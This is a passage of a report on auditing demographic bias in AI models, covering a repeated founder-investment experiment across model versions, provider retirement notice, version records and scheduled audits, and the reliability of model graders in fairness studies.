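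The design combined 36 names with six universities to make 216 founder profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers. The October round added five pitches.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same identifier, the name a customer's software uses to request a model. The identifier included a date, which is meant to fix the version. The table shows some of the effects on the amount GPT-4.1 invested, in standard deviations.

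| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than non-elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Female rather than male founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| UK rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

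The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so a change in wording cannot explain the differences. The pattern across all nine effects that Facchini measured changed significantly between the first two rounds (p = 0.005).

If each call counts as a separate observation, the disappearance of the French advantage is far too large to be due to chance. But the test used only six French names, and repeated calls with the same name provide little evidence about other names. When Facchini treated each name, rather than each call, as one observation, no single change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-4.1 responded differently to these prompts, but only weakly support a claim about French founders in general.

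The cause is also unknown. OpenAI could have changed the software around the model or replaced the model itself. The 2025 records do not include the name of the model that answered, so identifying it depends on the saved code that made the requests.

The noise estimate is also weak, because each 2026 model had only one repeat run. GPT-4.1 barely changed in those five weeks, but the preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. In euros, that preference nearly doubled, from about €37,000 per founder to about €71,000, because the amounts had also become more spread out. Facchini could not tell whether this was a lasting change or variation between runs.

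### What the replacement models inherited

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to a newer one. The table compares each original model's preference for elite universities with its successor's.

| Provider | Original, standard deviations | Successor, standard deviations | Original, euros | Successor, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
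| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

Mistral's gap more than doubled in standard deviations but shrank in euros, because the spread of its amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled in euros but hardly changed in standard deviations. An operator who tracks only the gap in standard deviations could therefore miss a change in how much money founders receive.

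DeepSeek's preference also shifted from how much money founders received towards which founders were funded. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. A monitor that covered only funded founders would have reported an improvement.

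All four successors differed from their originals when Facchini tested the nine effects together. For the elite preference alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day, so differences in the other three comparisons could also reflect other changes during the year between runs.

The direction of the preference was much more stable than its size. Elite founders received more in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October, six models each judged six pitches, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The other three all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

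This persistence is strong evidence, but only about one preference in one task. Facchini chose education because its effect was large, and does not claim that the preference is unfair. Education is not a legally protected characteristic, but sex is, and women received more than men in all 16 runs. That advantage grew in three of the four successors. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds, so those results are consistent with the theory but did not test predictions made in advance.

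### How much notice providers give

Facchini compared the providers' published policies with what happened to the tested models. DeepSeek's models ran on Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models.

| Company | Minimum notice for retiring a standard model | Notice for a tested model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
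| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date given |
| Google | None | 3.5 months |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the public contracts promised that a particular model would stay the same. Negotiated contracts with large customers may differ.

A model can also change without being retired. From 8 October 2026, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, which a customer looking only at the model's answers would not see. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

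### Would version records and repeat audits solve the problem?

Facchini proposes labeling every answer with the model version that produced it and running a new audit whenever the model changes. Version records would take little effort to keep and would have exposed Google's substitution. They would also let an operator separate its logs by version, as the benefits office does with its own model.

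They would not catch everything. Claude's preference changed while the model name returned with each answer stayed the same. A more detailed identifier could also cover safety filters and other software around the model, but the provider would still decide which changes to record. An operator that repeated its audit only after an announcement would miss unannounced changes.

A small scheduled test would help fill that gap. In Facchini's design, two runs of 5,400 calls each could reliably detect a change of 0.10 standard deviations in the effect of education or gender. Detecting a change of 0.20 takes about 1,350 calls per run. The operator could send the same prompts every week, correct for repeated testing, and run a full audit after an alert. The operator should track the decision and the amount separately, and save the exact prompts and scoring rules to be able to rule out its own changes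 as the cause.

Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because a bias they share may persist after any one model is replaced. Such an audit could show an operator what to look for in a new model, but the operator would still need to test that model, since the size of the elite preference ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the runs.

Notice matters most when a test finds a problem. Once the provider has shut down the previous version, an operator cannot return to it or run it alongside the new one to find out which caused the gap. The operator should compare the two while both are available, as Facchini did with OpenAI's models. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers avoids this difficulty because it decides when the model changes.

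### Measuring stereotypes in chatbot answers

Most chatbot answers are not decisions that can easily be counted, such as whether to invest. OpenAI addressed this problem in a 2024 study of fairness to the person using the chatbot, which it calls first-person fairness. The published version, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), covers six OpenAI models and 66 tasks in nine areas, such as writing and employment. The researchers took requests from real ChatGPT conversations and generated answers as if the user had a name associated with a different gender or race. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the differences between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype, which allowed them to analyse millions of conversations without people reading them.

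OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, reports that answer quality was the same across groups. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some areas on older models. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, produced more stereotypes.

Because these rates come from real requests, they are more representative than rates from invented prompts. But the study substituted the names in those requests, so it could not measure differences caused by what people ask or how they write. It also focused on English, two genders, and four racial and ethnic groups.

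### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI now uses the method as a regular test before launching models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a 2026 safety report, describes more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers. The test compares male and female names but does not cover race, and GPT-4o still grades the answers. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that the model performed on par with GPT-5.1, with no clear difference from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4.

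These scores come from prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so OpenAI divides them by ten to estimate bias in live use. The right divisor could differ from model to model. A newer model might also do well on prompts that were difficult for GPT-4o-mini while giving biased answers to other prompts.

An operator cannot build a reliable history from successive reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from different reports generally can't be compared because graders and datasets change. The settings used in testing also matter. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its *GPT-5.6 August Update* at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users have, so a business that uses a higher setting would need its own test.

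In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models for political bias on about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five ideological perspectives. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT answers in live use showed signs of political bias.

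That figure is low partly because few conversations concern politics. If 1% of answers concerned politics, the rate among those answers could be as high as 1%. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and one of the models under test. Neither this work nor the name tests compares the answers that different groups of real users received.

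### Can a model grade fairness reliably?

When harm is rare, small grading errors can badly distort its measured rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answer pairs contain a harmful stereotype. A grader catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs, which adds 999. The measured rate is then 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%.

An operator can reduce this error by showing the grader the same answers with the names exchanged. Mistakes that have nothing to do with the names should be equally common either way. If the grader flags 1.09% of pairs with the original names and 1.00% with the names exchanged, the difference of 0.09 percentage points is close to the true rate. Exchanging the names does not remove errors that depend on the names.

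Those errors can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose 1% of answers contain a harmful stereotype about group A, and another 1% contain one about group B. If the grader detects 90% of the stereotypes about group A but only 60% of those about group B, the measured rates will be 0.9% and 0.6%, and the system will appear to treat group B better.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial and ethnic ones, which gives some reason for concern about using it as a grader. High agreement can also be misleading if the sample contains few harmful answers, because a grader that never flagged anything would still be right about all the harmless ones.

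*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 language models as judges of court cases and found substantial inconsistency and bias in almost all of them. Demographic details had especially strong effects. A DeepSeek reasoning model did not have significantly fewer fairness problems. This evidence is indirect because the study did not test models that grade chatbots for fairness, but judging a case and grading an answer both involve applying a standard to a text.

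An operator should therefore have people rate a random sample of answers for each group, including some that the grader did not flag. The grader may also be a rented model that its provider updates without changing the name. Regrading a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals would detect such changes, because any lasting shift in those scores must come from the grader.
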